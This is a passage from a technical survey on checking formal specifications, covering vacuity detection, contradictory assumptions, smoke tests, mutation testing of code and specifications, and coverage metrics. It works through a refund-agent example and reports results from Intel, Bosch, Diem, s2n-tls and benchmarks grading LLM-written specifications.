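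Some definitions remove the alarm. According to Gurfinkel and Chechik, Namjoshi proposed in 2004 that a part of a rule should count as irrelevant only if no proof of the rule uses it. In the busy model, one can prove Rule A by noting that the payment state contains no big request and so needs no review. This proof uses "big", so there is no alarm. In the idle model, no review ever happens, so no proof can use "reviewed" and the alarm for the missing trigger remains. However, this definition would also leave the timer-driven agent unreported.

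### Reporting only triggers that never complete

Ben-David and colleagues were concerned that engineers might wait a long time for a vacuity check to finish and then find its results of no interest. They proposed a more practical check, temporal antecedent failure, which reports a rule only when its trigger never completes. It extends the older check for missing triggers to triggers that unfold over time.

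For example, in the three-state loop where q never comes right after p, the trigger "p, then q at the next moment" never completes, so the method reports the rule. It does not report Rule A in the busy model, because big requests do arrive. It also does not report the acknowledgement signal that is always on.

The method gets its answer from the automaton that the model checker has already built for the original rule, and it also gives a reason for the failure. It added a negligible amount to total running time in experiments by Ben-David and colleagues. In their experience, this kind of vacuity always indicates a problem in the model, the environment or the rule.

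That resembles IBM's early claim that vacuous passes always revealed a real problem, probably not by coincidence. The IBM researchers tested only one chosen part of each rule. Flaisher notes that for "every request is eventually followed by a grant", they checked whether requests never happen and ignored the case where grants come anyway. Their claim therefore did not cover the disputed alarm, which arises in the second case.

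Later tools tested every part of a rule, and users dismissed some of the resulting alarms. *Timed vacuity* makes the weaker claim that vacuous passes "typically" reveal problems. The early claim and the later experience are compatible because they concern different sets of alarms.

### What the case studies found

A 2002 case study by Purandare and Somenzi suggests that the dismissed kind of vacuity can still be valuable. According to Flaisher, they checked a floating-point multiplier against a rule about denormals, which are numbers too close to zero for the usual format. The rule was that if a computation is starting and neither input is a denormal, the output is not a denormal either. They tried 24 replacements, and 20 produced vacuous passes.

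Those 20 alarms led to three findings. The model of the environment never assigned a value to the "start" signal. An overflow could corrupt the top bit of the exponent. The multiplier never produced a denormal, whatever the inputs were, so the rule's whole condition was redundant. This last finding is the same kind of alarm as the refund agent's, and a tool that reported only incomplete triggers would have missed it. Flaisher attributes the findings to replacing each basic proposition separately and to noticing that the condition was redundant.

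The raw number of alarms can also be misleading. Many of the twenty alarms from this one rule must have shared a cause, so the count is a poor guide to how many problems there were or how noisy the tool was. An engineer who read the first few alarms and dismissed the rest might have found every problem, but she might also have missed the overflow.

Purandare and Somenzi checked the original CTL formula and all its altered versions in a single pass, reusing results between them. Checking the altered versions added very little running time in practice, although the worst case is much higher.

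Engineers at Intel built vacuity checking into a model checker for the company's own specification language. Flaisher reports that the vacuity checks exposed bugs in models, inaccurate rules, and wrong assumptions that excluded behaviour the engineers meant to allow. The team came to consider a verification task complete only after this analysis.

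## Contradictory assumptions and requirements

The vacuity checks described so far apply to a model that has passed. Other checks involve only the logic of a specification and its assumptions, and engineers can run many of them before any system exists.

### How a verifier proves a false postcondition

Blanchard, Correnson and colleagues (2024), in *No Smoke without Fire*, give a short C function with a false postcondition that a verifier accepts. The same mistake in Dafny looks like this:

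```
method Pay(amount: int) returns (paid: int)
  requires amount > 0
  requires amount < 0
  ensures paid == 42
{
  paid := amount;
}
```

The method returns whatever number it receives, so the postcondition is wrong for every input except 42. Dafny still accepts it. To prove the postcondition, Dafny looks for a counterexample using an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a list of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. Here the constraints are:

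1. amount > 0
2. amount < 0
3. paid = amount
4. paid ≠ 42

No values satisfy all four constraints, so there is no counterexample and the proof succeeds. But the first two already exclude every value, so `ensures paid == 43` would pass as well.

If another method contained a call to `Pay`, the verifier would try to prove `Pay`'s precondition there and fail. The mistake stays hidden only while nothing in the program calls `Pay`.

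Contracts for external code are riskier because the verifier has no function body to check them against. Blanchard and colleagues describe an external function whose contract specifies both that it changes nothing in memory and that it adds one to a variable. A program sets the variable to 0, calls the function and returns the result. Their verifier, the WP plug-in of the C analysis platform Frama-C, can use the contradiction to prove that the program returns 42.

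### Checking the formulas alone

The simplest check is whether a specification is satisfiable, meaning that at least one behaviour complies with it. A second check is whether it is always true. A formula is always true exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable, so the same procedure can perform both checks.

The second check catches G true and G(paid or not paid), which the one-occurrence vacuity check misses. It also catches a beginner's mistake described in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*. Someone who wants the refund agent to stay locked once it locks might write G(locked implies (locked U locked)). An "until" is satisfied as soon as its second part holds, and here that part already holds whenever the agent is locked, so the formula excludes nothing.

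Formulas can each be satisfiable but contradict each other, as "F big" and "G not big" do. A tool therefore has to check that the conjunction of all the assumptions is satisfiable, and do the same for the requirements.

A satisfiable set of requirements can still be impossible to implement. A specification is realizable if some system can satisfy it whatever inputs the system receives. G(not big) is satisfiable but not realizable, since no refund agent can guarantee it when customers decide what to ask for. For LTL, checking satisfiability is PSPACE-complete, while checking realizability is 2EXPTIME-complete.

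Deadlines create another kind of conflict. *Scalable Analysis of Real-Time Requirements* (Langenfeld, Dietsch and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with two rules. C must come on within five seconds after B, and C must stay off for at least two seconds after A. If A and B happen together, a system can satisfy both rules by waiting two seconds and then switching C on. But if B happens first, the system waits, and A happens four seconds later, then C has to be both on and off at the fifth second. The rules are satisfiable, but a system can follow them and still reach a state where every next step breaks a rule. Langenfeld and colleagues call such a set of rules rt-inconsistent, short for "real-time inconsistent".

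### Smoke tests

A contradiction can also appear partway through a program, for example in a loop invariant (a condition that should hold on every pass through a loop). A tool can look for one with a smoke test, which inserts the claim `false` at some point in the program and tries to prove it. The engineer wants the proof to fail, because it can succeed only if no execution that satisfies the annotations reaches that point. At the start of `Pay`, the proof succeeds immediately.

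Frama-C runs these tests when the user adds the option `-wp-smoke-tests`. It places them at the start of functions and loops, and after branches and calls. It skips most straight-line code, where one test covers the statements that follow. The feature is still in version 32.0, according to Frama-C's *Module Wp.WpReached*.

Some unreachable code is deliberate. A function may check for division by zero even though its precondition excludes zero. An engineer can mark that branch with an assertion of `false`, which turns off the warning.

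A smoke test can miss a contradiction. The solver may find that the constraints conflict, find that they don't, or run out of time. The tool warns only in the first case, so a contradiction that takes too long to find goes unreported.

Blanchard and colleagues report on a JavaCard virtual machine, the software that runs programs on smart cards, with over 7,000 lines of C and more than 30,000 lines of specification. Frama-C generated 2,350 smoke tests for it, which added about 8% to the proof time and raised 37 alarms. All 37 concerned code that was unreachable for a known reason, so the tests found no mistakes in the finished specification. They were more useful to the engineers early in the project, while assumptions were still being added. Reducing the time limit per test from two seconds to one eliminated five of the 37 alarms, while raising it to as much as ten seconds produced no new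 ones.

Rust programmers can instead use Kani (2023), a verifier whose `cover` statement searches for an execution that reaches a given line. If it finds one, Kani can turn it into a unit test. The execution is direct evidence that the line is reachable, which a smoke test that times out does not provide.

Certora makes a verifier for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Its users write rules out of `require` statements, which are assumptions, and `assert` statements, which are claims to prove. By default the verifier marks a vacuous rule as verified, according to Certora's *Vacuity*. Users have to turn on the checks in Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks*:

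| Check | What it reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuity | No execution reaches the end of the rule | requiring x > 2 and x < 1 |
| Assert tautology | The assertion holds even without the assumptions | x < 2 or x ≥ 2 |
| Trivial invariant | The invariant holds in every state, including unreachable ones | x² ≥ 0 |
| Assertion structure | A simpler assertion would also pass | x < 5 implies x ≥ 0, where x cannot be negative |
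| Redundant require | An assumption excludes nothing new | requiring x > 3, then x > 2 |

The basic mode runs only the vacuity and trivial-invariant checks. Certora recommends starting with this mode, because the advanced mode flags some correct rules.

Contradictions are often harder to see than the one in the table. In another of Certora's examples, a rule deposits money and then transfers it, using the same transaction details for both calls. The deposit fails unless the transaction carries money, and the transfer fails if it does, so no execution reaches the assertion, although each `require` in the rule is reasonable.

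### Which assumptions a proof used

When an SMT solver finds that a list of constraints is unsatisfiable, it can also return an unsatisfiable core, which is a part of the list that is unsatisfiable by itself. For `Pay`, the core could be constraints 1 and 2. This core doesn't include constraint 4, the negated postcondition, so the solver could complete the proof without using the postcondition.

Dafny (2023) introduced two options that use this to produce warnings, `--warn-contradictory-assumptions` and `--warn-redundant-assumptions`. The first warns when the goal is missing from the core, and the second warns when an assumption is not used in any proof. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) explains that Dafny attaches a label to each assumption, goal and program statement, and that the solver returns the labels in the core. If a statement's label never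 appears in a core, the specification does not constrain that statement, so cores are also useful for measuring coverage.

In one example, an unfinished function `Find` is specified to return a position strictly between two given positions. When a caller passes 0 and 1, no whole number meets this requirement, so Dafny can prove an assertion that the list [42, 43] contains 45 at the returned position. The range requirement can be met for positions further apart, so the fault depends on the arguments. With the first option on, Dafny warns that it proved the assertion from contradictory assumptions.

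The second warning can reveal a specification that is too weak. Tomb and Joshi show a binary search with a precondition that the list is sorted, but no postcondition. Dafny reports the precondition as unnecessary because the only thing to prove is that the search stays within the list, which it does even when the list is unsorted. An engineer could delete the precondition, or she might notice that nobody has specified what the search should return. A postcondition saying that −1 means "not in the list" would make the precondition necessary again.

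Tomb and Joshi's analysis of four code bases produced 707 warnings, about three-quarters of them for redundant assumptions or assertions. Another 69 came from a contradiction in Dafny's background axioms, which its developers have since fixed. Smoke tests had also exposed errors in Frama-C's library of axioms. Errors in axioms are worse than a mistake in one contract because a contradictory axiom can affect proofs in any program that relies on it.

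The analysis increased average proof time by 20% to 73%, mostly because of a few hard proofs. The median changed by only −4% to 6%. On the one code base where Tomb and Joshi could also run an existing smoke-test tool, that tool took longer and gave 2,897 warnings, compared with 78 from the analysis. Frama-C's 37 alarms suggest that the high number of warnings came from that tool and not from smoke testing in general.

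Cores can miss contradictions too. Solvers don't guarantee the smallest core, so a core may include the goal unnecessarily. There may also be several cores. For example, if the postcondition of `Pay` were `paid == amount`, the solver could prove it from constraint 3 without using the contradictory preconditions. Dafny would then not report a contradiction, but a smoke test at the start of the method would still find it.

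### Requirements that are vacuous in every system

A satisfiable set of requirements can still contain one that has no effect. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* defines this fault for LTL in two ways. Under the first definition, one particular part of the formula makes no difference in any model that satisfies the formula. Under the second, every model that satisfies the formula does so vacuously.

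The two definitions are equivalent, although the second looks broader because it allows a different part to be irrelevant in each model. If a formula fails the first definition, each of its parts matters in some model where the formula holds. These models can be combined into one that can start in any of them. An LTL formula holds in a model if it holds on every execution, so the formula holds in the combined model. Every part also matters there, because it matters in one of the original models. The formula is therefore not vacuous in the combined model, so it fails the second definition too.

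A tool can test whether part of a formula is redundant by looking for an execution that satisfies the original formula but violates the version with that part altered. If no such execution exists, the part is redundant. This is a satisfiability check, so it needs at most polynomial memory.

Such redundancy is easy to create when several people write requirements. One person might require a review to eventually follow any moment when the office is open, and another might require the same for when it is closed. If a third rule is that the office is always open or closed, the first two together just mean that reviews keep happening forever. This may be harmless, and the writers might keep both rules so they can refine them separately. An earlier study found that 9 of a set of 17 formulas in a real hardware specification were redundant.

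Post, Hoenicke and Podelski (2011), in *Vacuous Real-time Requirements*, look for requirements with triggers that the rest of the set makes impossible. Their example concerns a driver-assistance function:

**Requirement 1:** After the button has been pressed for more than 5 seconds, the assist function must not stay off for more than 10 seconds.

**Requirement 2:** The button is never pressed for more than 3 seconds.

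A car in which nobody touches the button satisfies both requirements, so a satisfiability check finds nothing wrong. To find the problem, Post and colleagues treat Requirement 1 as a ban on a sequence in which the button is pressed for more than 5 seconds while the function is off, and the function then stays off for more than 10 seconds. Removing the last step gives a simpler and stronger ban on pressing the button for more than 5 seconds while the function is off. Requirement 2 already guarantees that this never happens, so the two bans are equivalent when Requirement 2 holds, and the 10-second limit has no effect.

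The tool turns each requirement into an automaton with clocks that tracks how much of the banned sequence has happened. It runs the automata together and checks whether they can reach the last stage before a violation. Reaching that stage for Requirement 1 would require a clock to pass 5 seconds, but Requirement 2 limits the press to 3 seconds. One possible repair is to apply Requirement 2 only before the car has started.

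Post and colleagues tried the tool on ten sets of requirements from Bosch, the car-parts manufacturer, after engineers had reviewed them by hand. Eight sets had no vacuity, one was too large to check, and one had a mistake. In that set, requirement 71 applied when the accelerator pedal was at 0. Requirement 3 gave the pedal's range as "between 0 and 100", which someone had formalized as excluding 0. More than 60 requirements separated the two, so a reviewer could easily miss the conflict.

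Langenfeld and colleagues later checked ten larger Bosch sets, with 1,833 requirements in total, and found nine vacuous requirements in three of the sets. That is about 0.5%, far below the 20% of formulas that IBM found trivially valid in first runs. The figures measure different things, because IBM counted a formula if it was trivial in one new and possibly faulty model, while a Bosch requirement counted only if it was trivial in every system that satisfied the whole set. Timing conflicts were much more common. The tool reported 300 cases of rt-inconsistency across eight sets, although many may share a cause, since one set of 100 requirements accounted for 109 of them.

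In *Scalable Redundancy Detection for Real-Time Requirements*, Henkel, Hauff and colleagues (2024) extended the search to any requirement that the others already imply. They found 22 such requirements in almost the same ten sets, but 40 checks did not finish. They regard vacuity as almost always a defect, but a redundant requirement may be intentional, for instance because a regulation demands it.

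A test file from the University of Freiburg contains two conflicting requirements that the vacuity check misses. One requires a signal to last less than 5 seconds once it comes on, and the other requires it to last at least 15 seconds. The signal therefore can't come on without the system eventually getting stuck. The tool doesn't report vacuity, because both requirements can still reach their last stage before the conflict occurs, but it does report rt-inconsistency.

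### Rule A passes

Rule A, G(big implies F reviewed), has none of these faults. An agent that stays idle satisfies it, and an agent that ignores a big request violates it, so it is neither contradictory nor always true. By reviewing every big request, an agent can comply whatever the customers do. The rule is also not inherently vacuous, because it holds non-vacuously in the full refund model.

*A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* includes a stricter setting, for early design stages, that flags any formula with a stronger version that some system could satisfy. It would flag Rule A because an agent could keep reviewing forever. But it would also flag Rule B because an agent could refuse to pay anything after a big request. Neither warning would show that Rule A allows payment before review.

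Payment before review is consistent with everything the company wrote down, so a solver will find no contradiction. Certora's *Checking Specifications* describes vacuity checks as useful but a poor measure of coverage, and recommends mutation testing for measuring coverage.

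## Mutation testing of specifications

Rule A passes every check described so far. Those checks examine a rule on its own, alongside other rules and assumptions, or in a single model. Mutation testing also tries the rule on altered systems. Software testers have used the method since the 1970s to find out whether a test suite would notice a bug. When engineers apply it to verification, the specification takes the place of the test suite:

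1. Start with an implementation or model that the verifier accepts.
2. Make one small change, such as replacing + with − or swapping two steps. The changed copy is a mutant.
3. Verify the mutant against the original specification.
4. If verification fails, the specification has "killed" the mutant. If it succeeds, the mutant survives, and the specification allows whatever the mutant does.
5. Repeat with other changes, then read the survivors.

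The mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by the number of mutants that behave differently from the original. The table shows five mutants of the full refund model.

| Change to the model | Rule A | Rule B | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays first, and the review follows | survives | killed | killed |
| Agent pays with no review | killed | killed | killed |
| Agent stops forever at a big request | killed | survives | killed |
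| Agent goes idle after the review without paying | survives | survives | survives |
| Agent may pay again before going idle | survives | survives | survives |
| **Mutation score** | 2/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 |

The first row shows the fault in Rule A that the earlier checks missed, which can't be seen from the scores because Rules A and B both get 2/5. A mutation score counts every mutant equally, but the company cares much more about payment before review than about an agent that stalls. An engineer therefore learns more from reading the surviving mutants than from comparing scores.

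The last two mutants survive both rules. Going idle without paying may be fine if the reviewer refused the refund. Paying twice is almost certainly a fault, and the company would need a third rule to exclude it.

Mutation testing can expose a weak rule even if the original system is wrong. Suppose the company's agent already paid before the review. Swapping the two steps would then produce the correct agent as a mutant, and Rule A would accept both versions. An engineer would see from this that the rule does not specify the order.

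### Which survivors matter

Some mutants survive because they do exactly what the original does. In *Finding Specification Blind Spots via Fuzz Testing*, Ji and Xu give an example from the Diem Payment Network, a set of blockchain programs. The code subtracts an amount from a balance, but sets the balance to 0 if the amount is greater than or equal to the balance. The mutant changes "greater than or equal to" to "greater than". This matters only when the two numbers are equal, and then the subtraction gives 0 anyway. No correct specification can kill an equivalent mutant like this one, and no algorithm can recognize all equivalent mutants.

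Other mutants change behavior in ways the author meant to allow. One Diem function multiplies a gas price by a number of gas units to get a fee. In one call both numbers are 0, and the specification depends only on their product, so changing either one to 1 doesn't affect the proof. Killing this mutant would require a rule about the individual numbers, which don't matter here.

*SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark in which language models resolve software issues with machine-checked proofs, shows that such surviving mutants occur even under strong specifications. Its specifications rejected 25,163 of 25,457 mutants of the reference solutions. Some of the other 294 changed values that the specification deliberately leaves free. A specification that also rejected those would be too strong, because it would accept only one way of writing the answer.

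Ji and Xu use a program's existing tests to help decide which survivors matter. Tests and specifications are based on the same requirements but are often written by different people, who are unlikely to omit the same thing. Suppose a function adds one to every number in a list, and its postcondition says that each number in the result is one more than the number at the same position in the input. A mutant that also deletes the last number satisfies the postcondition, which doesn't mention the list's length. But a test that expects [1, 2, 3] from [0, 1, 2] fails on the mutant. Whoever wrote the test therefore knew the requirement, and its absence from the specification is probably a mistake.

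Their tool, FAST, runs both the verifier and the tests on each mutant:

| Verifier | Tests | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| accepts | fail | The specification lacks a requirement |
| accepts | pass, and cover the change | The specification allows the change on purpose |
| accepts | pass, but do not cover the change | Unclear, so a person has to look |
| rejects | pass | The tests may be too weak |
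| rejects | fail | Both work as expected |

A failed test is stronger evidence here than a passed one, because a test can run the changed code without checking what that code did. The second row may therefore include some mistakes.

### Blind spots in two verified systems

Ji and Xu applied FAST to two systems that specialists had already specified and verified. Ji's master's thesis, *Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems* (2023), covers the same work and other reasons a verified program can be wrong, such as errors in the verification tools.

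Diem was small enough for FAST to try a change at each of 404 places in the code. FAST also tried combinations of up to three changes. Sixteen mutants survived, of which eight failed the tests, and manual review found five more that revealed real omissions. Diem's specifications now include the missing requirements for all 13. The remaining three were the equivalent mutant and the two harmless changes to the fee calculation.

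One of the 13 omissions was a security hole. At the end of each transaction, Diem adds one to the account's sequence number so that nobody can submit the same transaction again. A mutant that added zero passed verification, though a unit test caught it. Adding one postcondition to the specification fixed the omission.

The other system was s2n-tls, Amazon's implementation of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. It had 6,772 places to change, and verification took tens of minutes, so FAST could not try every mutant. It borrowed a strategy from fuzzers, tools that search for bugs by feeding programs many random inputs and building on the promising ones. FAST treats each mutant as an input to the verifier. If a mutant fails verification but causes fewer errors than the version it came from, FAST keeps it and changes it further. It also keeps mutants that cause new kinds of error, because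 they may lead to mutants it would not otherwise reach.

In 72 hours FAST found 348 survivors. Ji and Xu examined 22 and concluded that 21 revealed blind spots in the specification. They gave priority to survivors that failed tests, which were the most suspicious, so this proportion cannot be extended to all 348. Six of the 21 had passed the tests, which did not cover the changed code. One of these six mutants reversed a check that a pointer was not null, so the program would crash if it reached the next line.

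Most survivors needed only one change. Testers often make one change at a time because of the coupling effect, the hypothesis that tests which catch simple faults also catch most complex ones. The Diem results fit this hypothesis, since trying every pair of changes revealed nothing new. But in s2n-tls, nine survivors combined changes in different places. Two of these changes together disabled a check that a block of memory was valid before the program cleared it, although the verifier rejected each change on its own.

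### Mutants the verifier cannot decide

A mutant can fail verification even though its behaviour satisfies the specification. Many verifiers need hints from the programmer, such as loop invariants. If a mutation changes a loop, the old invariant may no longer hold, and the proof then fails regardless of the postcondition. Ji and Xu acknowledge that FAST can miss gaps for this reason. Verification can also fail because the verifier runs out of time.

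Counting a mutant as killed when its proof is undecided, or fails somewhere other than the postcondition, makes a specification look stronger than it is. Even `ensures true`, which excludes no output, can then appear to kill mutants. A careful report would list undecided mutants separately and record whether each failure came from the postcondition or from another part of the proof.

Some mutants should be excluded from the mutation score. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) uses mutation results as feedback when training models to insert assertions partway through a program. It scores an assertion only on mutants where the changed line comes before the assertion and the program can still reach the assertion. An assertion cannot catch a fault that happens after it. If no mutant qualifies, the assertion gets no score, so missing evidence counts as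 neither success nor failure.

### Which changes to make

Mutation testing can reveal a gap in a specification only if one of the generated mutants exposes it. FAST's changes include swapping arithmetic operators, altering constants and exchanging the branches of an "if" statement. All of them preserve types so that the mutants compile. None of them deletes the code for a whole requirement, such as the step that records each refund, though a smaller change might happen to have the same effect.

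Studying real bugs is one way to choose more realistic changes. *MutDafny* (Amaral and Mendes, 2025) combines operators from existing mutation tools with new ones based on bug fixes in public Dafny projects, for a total of 40. Amaral and Mendes ran the tool on 794 Dafny programs and manually analysed some of the surviving mutants. They found five weak specifications, or about one for every 241 lines of code. MutDafny doesn't need test cases, so it suits projects that have a proof but few tests. However, a person has to judge the survivors without tests to help sort them.

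### Changing the specification

The reverse approach keeps the implementation fixed and changes the specification. If the implementation also satisfies a stronger version, the original specification allows behavior that the implementation never exhibits, and an engineer can ask whether that freedom was intentional.

Goldweber, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IronSpec*, built a tool that does this for Dafny. It makes one change at a time, such as replacing ≤ with <, and then filters the results:

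1. It discards a changed postcondition if the original implies it. Such a version is equivalent or weaker, so it would pass anyway.
2. It discards versions that make the specification vacuous.
3. It runs the full proof again with each remaining version, and keeps those that pass.

The tool then determines which surviving versions imply others and shows the engineer only the strongest. For preconditions, the first step looks for weaker versions instead, because a contract guarantees more if it covers more inputs.

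IronSpec does not handle temporal formulas, but the same idea works on Rule A. Replacing F with X gives G(big implies X reviewed), which is stronger and also holds in the refund model. Unlike the stronger rule, Rule A lets other things happen between a big request and its review, including a payment, so an engineer who compares the two rules may discover the fault. In Rule B, replacing W with U gives a stronger rule that also holds. Only the original allows the agent to stall forever, which is the behaviour that survived Rule B in the table.

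The stronger version is a clue, but it may not be a good replacement. The version with X, for example, is the overly strong rule from the first section. Vacuity detection only substitutes *true* or *false*, so it never introduces X or U.

Goldweber and colleagues chose to change specifications because they are usually shorter than programs, and because a tool can often prove that one specification is weaker than another. Ji and Xu chose to change code because they can then run the tests on it. If only the specification changes, the program still passes all its tests, so the tests can't help determine whether the gap was intentional. Small changes to a specification are also unlikely to add a clause that is missing altogether. For example, changing ≤ to < in a sorting specification will not add the requirement that the output contain the same elements as the input.

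Goldweber and colleagues tested 14 specifications, six of them from real verified systems, and found ten bugs across those six. Mutation was one of three methods they used, and it provided the first clue for two of the bugs:

- **daisy-nfsd**, a verified file server, had a specification that allowed some operations to return an error every time. Its developers already knew about this.
- **Distributed Validator Technology**, a protocol for running an Ethereum validator on several machines, had a specification that described an attacker's possible actions incorrectly. Goldweber and colleagues showed that this could lead to a safety violation.

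A much simpler method found five of the other bugs. It checks whether the postconditions mention each input and output, without running the verifier. One of these bugs was in an Amazon encryption library, where the specification would have accepted an encryption function that always returned a single zero byte. The remaining three were found through handwritten proofs about particular cases. On this evidence, it makes sense to run the simple check first.

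Mutation produced 61 surviving specifications, many of them from small examples with planted bugs. Goldweber and colleagues classed 13 of the 61, about one in five, as false alarms. All 13 were among the 25 that came from the real systems, so about half the alarms on real code were false.

Eleven of the false alarms came from one system's description of an attacker. A stronger version of that description allows the attacker fewer actions, and a protocol that is safe against the original attacker is also safe against a more restricted one. The proof therefore still passes, even though nothing is wrong with the original description. The same kind of false alarm is likely whenever engineers mutate an assumption about the environment as if it were a requirement on the system.

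How long mutation testing takes depends mainly on how long the proof takes. Testing one part of the file server's specification took under five minutes on a cluster of 21 machines, while testing one part of the validator protocol's specification took over three hours.

### Grading specifications written by language models

Researchers also use mutation scores to grade specifications that language models write. They can then give `ensures true` a low score without first writing a perfect specification for comparison.

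**FormalBench.** *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (Le-Cong, Le and Murray, 2025) introduced FormalBench, a benchmark of 700 short Java programs. A language model writes a specification for each program in JML, a specification language for Java, and OpenJML checks the specification against the program. FormalBench measures completeness using mutants of the program. A tool called Major generates the mutants, a filter removes those that are probably equivalent to the original, and OpenJML checks each remaining mutant against the same specification. In a sample of 232 mutants that passed the filter, only three were equivalent.

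The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini, along with several smaller open models. Most of their specifications failed verification even on the original program. With prompts that divided the task into steps, DeepSeek-V3 had the best success rate, 16.6%, and a completeness score of 89.6%. Letting the models repair their errors raised the best success rates to about 20%.

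A completeness score near 90% sounds good, but it needs careful reading:

- It covers few specifications. CodeLlama scored 100% with the simplest prompt, at a success rate of 0.1%, which is about one program out of 700.
- It counts a mutant as killed whenever OpenJML does not confirm that the mutant satisfies the specification. This includes timeouts and other undecided results, so the score may be too high.
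- It is an average over mutants, and a weak specification can kill most of them. When people judged 20 specifications, the ones they considered complete scored 0.91 on average, and the incomplete ones still scored 0.77.

The scores did agree fairly well with people's judgments about which of two specifications was more complete, so they seem more useful for ranking specifications than for deciding whether one is strong enough. *KBSpec* (2026), a system that gives language models a growing store of knowledge about JML, uses the same measure, averaged over the specifications that pass verification.

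*POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) uses 420 functions from 121 real projects, half in Python and half in Java. Models wrote postconditions from the code, its documentation or both. Zhang and Zhai ran the postconditions during the projects' tests, without trying to prove them. They called a set of postconditions correct if the original function never violated it in the tests, and complete if it was correct and killed every mutant.

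Standard tools generated some of the mutants by making small rule-based changes, and GPT-4o mini generated the rest by rewriting single lines to introduce a defect. Zhang and Zhai kept a mutant only if it failed the project's tests. This removes equivalent mutants, because a mutant that fails a test must behave differently from the original. Each function had more than 20 mutants on average.

The table gives the results for a single attempt, averaged over both languages and all three kinds of input.

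| Model | Correct | Complete | Share of correct sets that were complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 25.5% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 20.7% | 33% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21.4% | 9.4% | 44% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.8% | 5.5% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.0% | 4.4% | 40% |

Claude wrote correct postconditions most often, but GPT-5 wrote complete ones more often, so ranking the models by correctness alone would put the wrong one first for anyone worried about weak specifications. With five attempts per function, GPT-5 produced at least one correct set of postconditions for 80% of functions and at least one complete set for 45%.

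Giving the models a short guide to the specification language improved correctness more than completeness. The share of Claude's specifications that were correct rose from 63% to 81%, while the share that were complete rose from 21% to 28%. The models had made many mistakes with the language, but fixing these did not make their specifications describe the functions' behaviour much more fully.

Zhang and Zhai also examined 50 cases where correct postconditions from GPT-5 or Claude had missed a mutant. In 78% of them, the postconditions constrained the return value too loosely. For a function that calculates the distance between two points, one set required the result to be a non-negative number, and zero exactly when the points are the same, but did not specify the distance between different points. Another 16% involved changes to an object's stored data that the postconditions did not cover.

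The results from the two benchmarks differ less than they appear to. A specification that kills 22 of 24 mutants would score 92% on FormalBench but count as incomplete on PostcondBench. PostcondBench's stricter measure is closer to what matters in verification, where one permitted fault can be enough to cause harm, but it also depends more on which mutants are in the set.

Zhang and Zhai tested how much the completeness rate depends on which mutants are used. Removing any single type of rule-based change altered the rate by less than one percentage point, but removing all the mutants written by GPT-4o mini raised Claude's rate from 21% to 29%. Many postconditions that looked complete against rule-based mutants therefore missed faults that a language model had introduced.

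Keeping only mutants that fail the tests also excludes faults that the tests cannot detect. A project most needs a specification for those faults. In s2n-tls, the mutant with the reversed pointer check passed every test, so this filter would have removed it.

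## Coverage metrics for specifications

Mutation testing gives an engineer a list of changes to a system that her specification accepts. A coverage metric makes those changes systematically and measures which parts of the system could change without causing any rule to fail, so it can also show where the gaps are.

Software testers usually measure coverage as the share of a program's code that the tests run. Ji and Xu call this the de facto standard for judging test suites, and they see the lack of a comparable measure for specifications as a problem. Code coverage does not carry over to model checking, because a model checker explores every reachable state whatever rule it is checking. Hoskote (2002) explains in *Property coverage in formal verification* that a naive version would give every rule a meaningless 100%.

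### Flipping one signal in one state

*Coverage estimation for symbolic model checking* (Hoskote, Kam and colleagues, 1999) proposed a metric for rules that a model checker has already verified. The engineer chooses a signal, which is a fact that is true or false in each state, such as "paid", and flips it in one state without changing the rest of the model. If a rule that held before now fails, the rule covers that state for that signal. Coverage is the fraction of reachable states that at least one rule covers.

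The refund model has four states, and "paid" is true only in the last one. The table shows the effect of flipping "paid" in each state.

| State | What the changed agent does | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle | pays without a request | holds | holds |
| big request | pays before the review, and again after it | holds | **fails** |
| reviewed | pays during the review, and again after it | holds | holds |
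| paid | never pays | holds | holds |

Rule A covers no states for "paid", and Rule B covers one in four. Zero coverage is a useful warning because it means Rule A does not limit when the agent pays.

Combining signals can hide the warning. Rule A does cover the reviewed state for the signal "reviewed", so its coverage for the two signals together is 25%. In *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking*, Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi recommend looking at each signal separately before merging the results. They also exclude signals that the environment controls. The customers decide whether "big" is true, so we would learn nothing about the agent by flipping it.

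### Uncovered does not always mean faulty

Rule B leaves three states uncovered for "paid", and they don't all matter equally. An agent that pays without a request is clearly at fault, and so is one that pays twice. The company could exclude both with another rule:

**Rule C:** (not paid W big) and G(paid implies X(not paid W big))

The agent may not pay before the first big request, and after each payment it may not pay again until another big request arrives. Rule C covers the first three states in the table, which raises coverage to 75%.

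The last state stays uncovered because no rule requires payment. This may be what the company wants, since the reviewer can refuse a refund. The engineer could reach 100% coverage by adding Rule D, G(reviewed implies F paid), which holds in the model. But Rule D is too strong because it would reject any agent that withholds payment after a refusal, so adding it would raise coverage but make the specification worse.

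Hoskote solves this by letting the user exclude "don't care" states, where the signal's value is irrelevant, from the calculation. With the payment state excluded, Rules B and C have full coverage for "paid". Hoskote recommends 100% coverage for every main output and every significant signal. Chockler and colleagues are less sure that high coverage is a good goal, because a specification should also leave designers some freedom.

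Full coverage for a signal does not rule out every fault either. Rules B, C and D together cover all four states for "paid", yet an agent that stops forever at a big request satisfies them. Flipping "paid" doesn't add or remove steps, so it can't produce this agent. Chockler and colleagues therefore also consider flips of control signals, which help determine the next state. Flipping a control signal in a state redirects the steps that lead into that state to a different state.

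### Results from Intel

Hoskote's patent, which Intel owns, reports results for circuits from a microprocessor design. Engineers had already verified the rules before measuring coverage.

| Circuit and signal | Rules | Coverage | Time to verify | Time to measure coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority buffer, high-priority count | 5 | 100% | 59.3 s | 60.4 s |
| Priority buffer, low-priority count | 5 | 99.98% | 61.4 s | 71.3 s |
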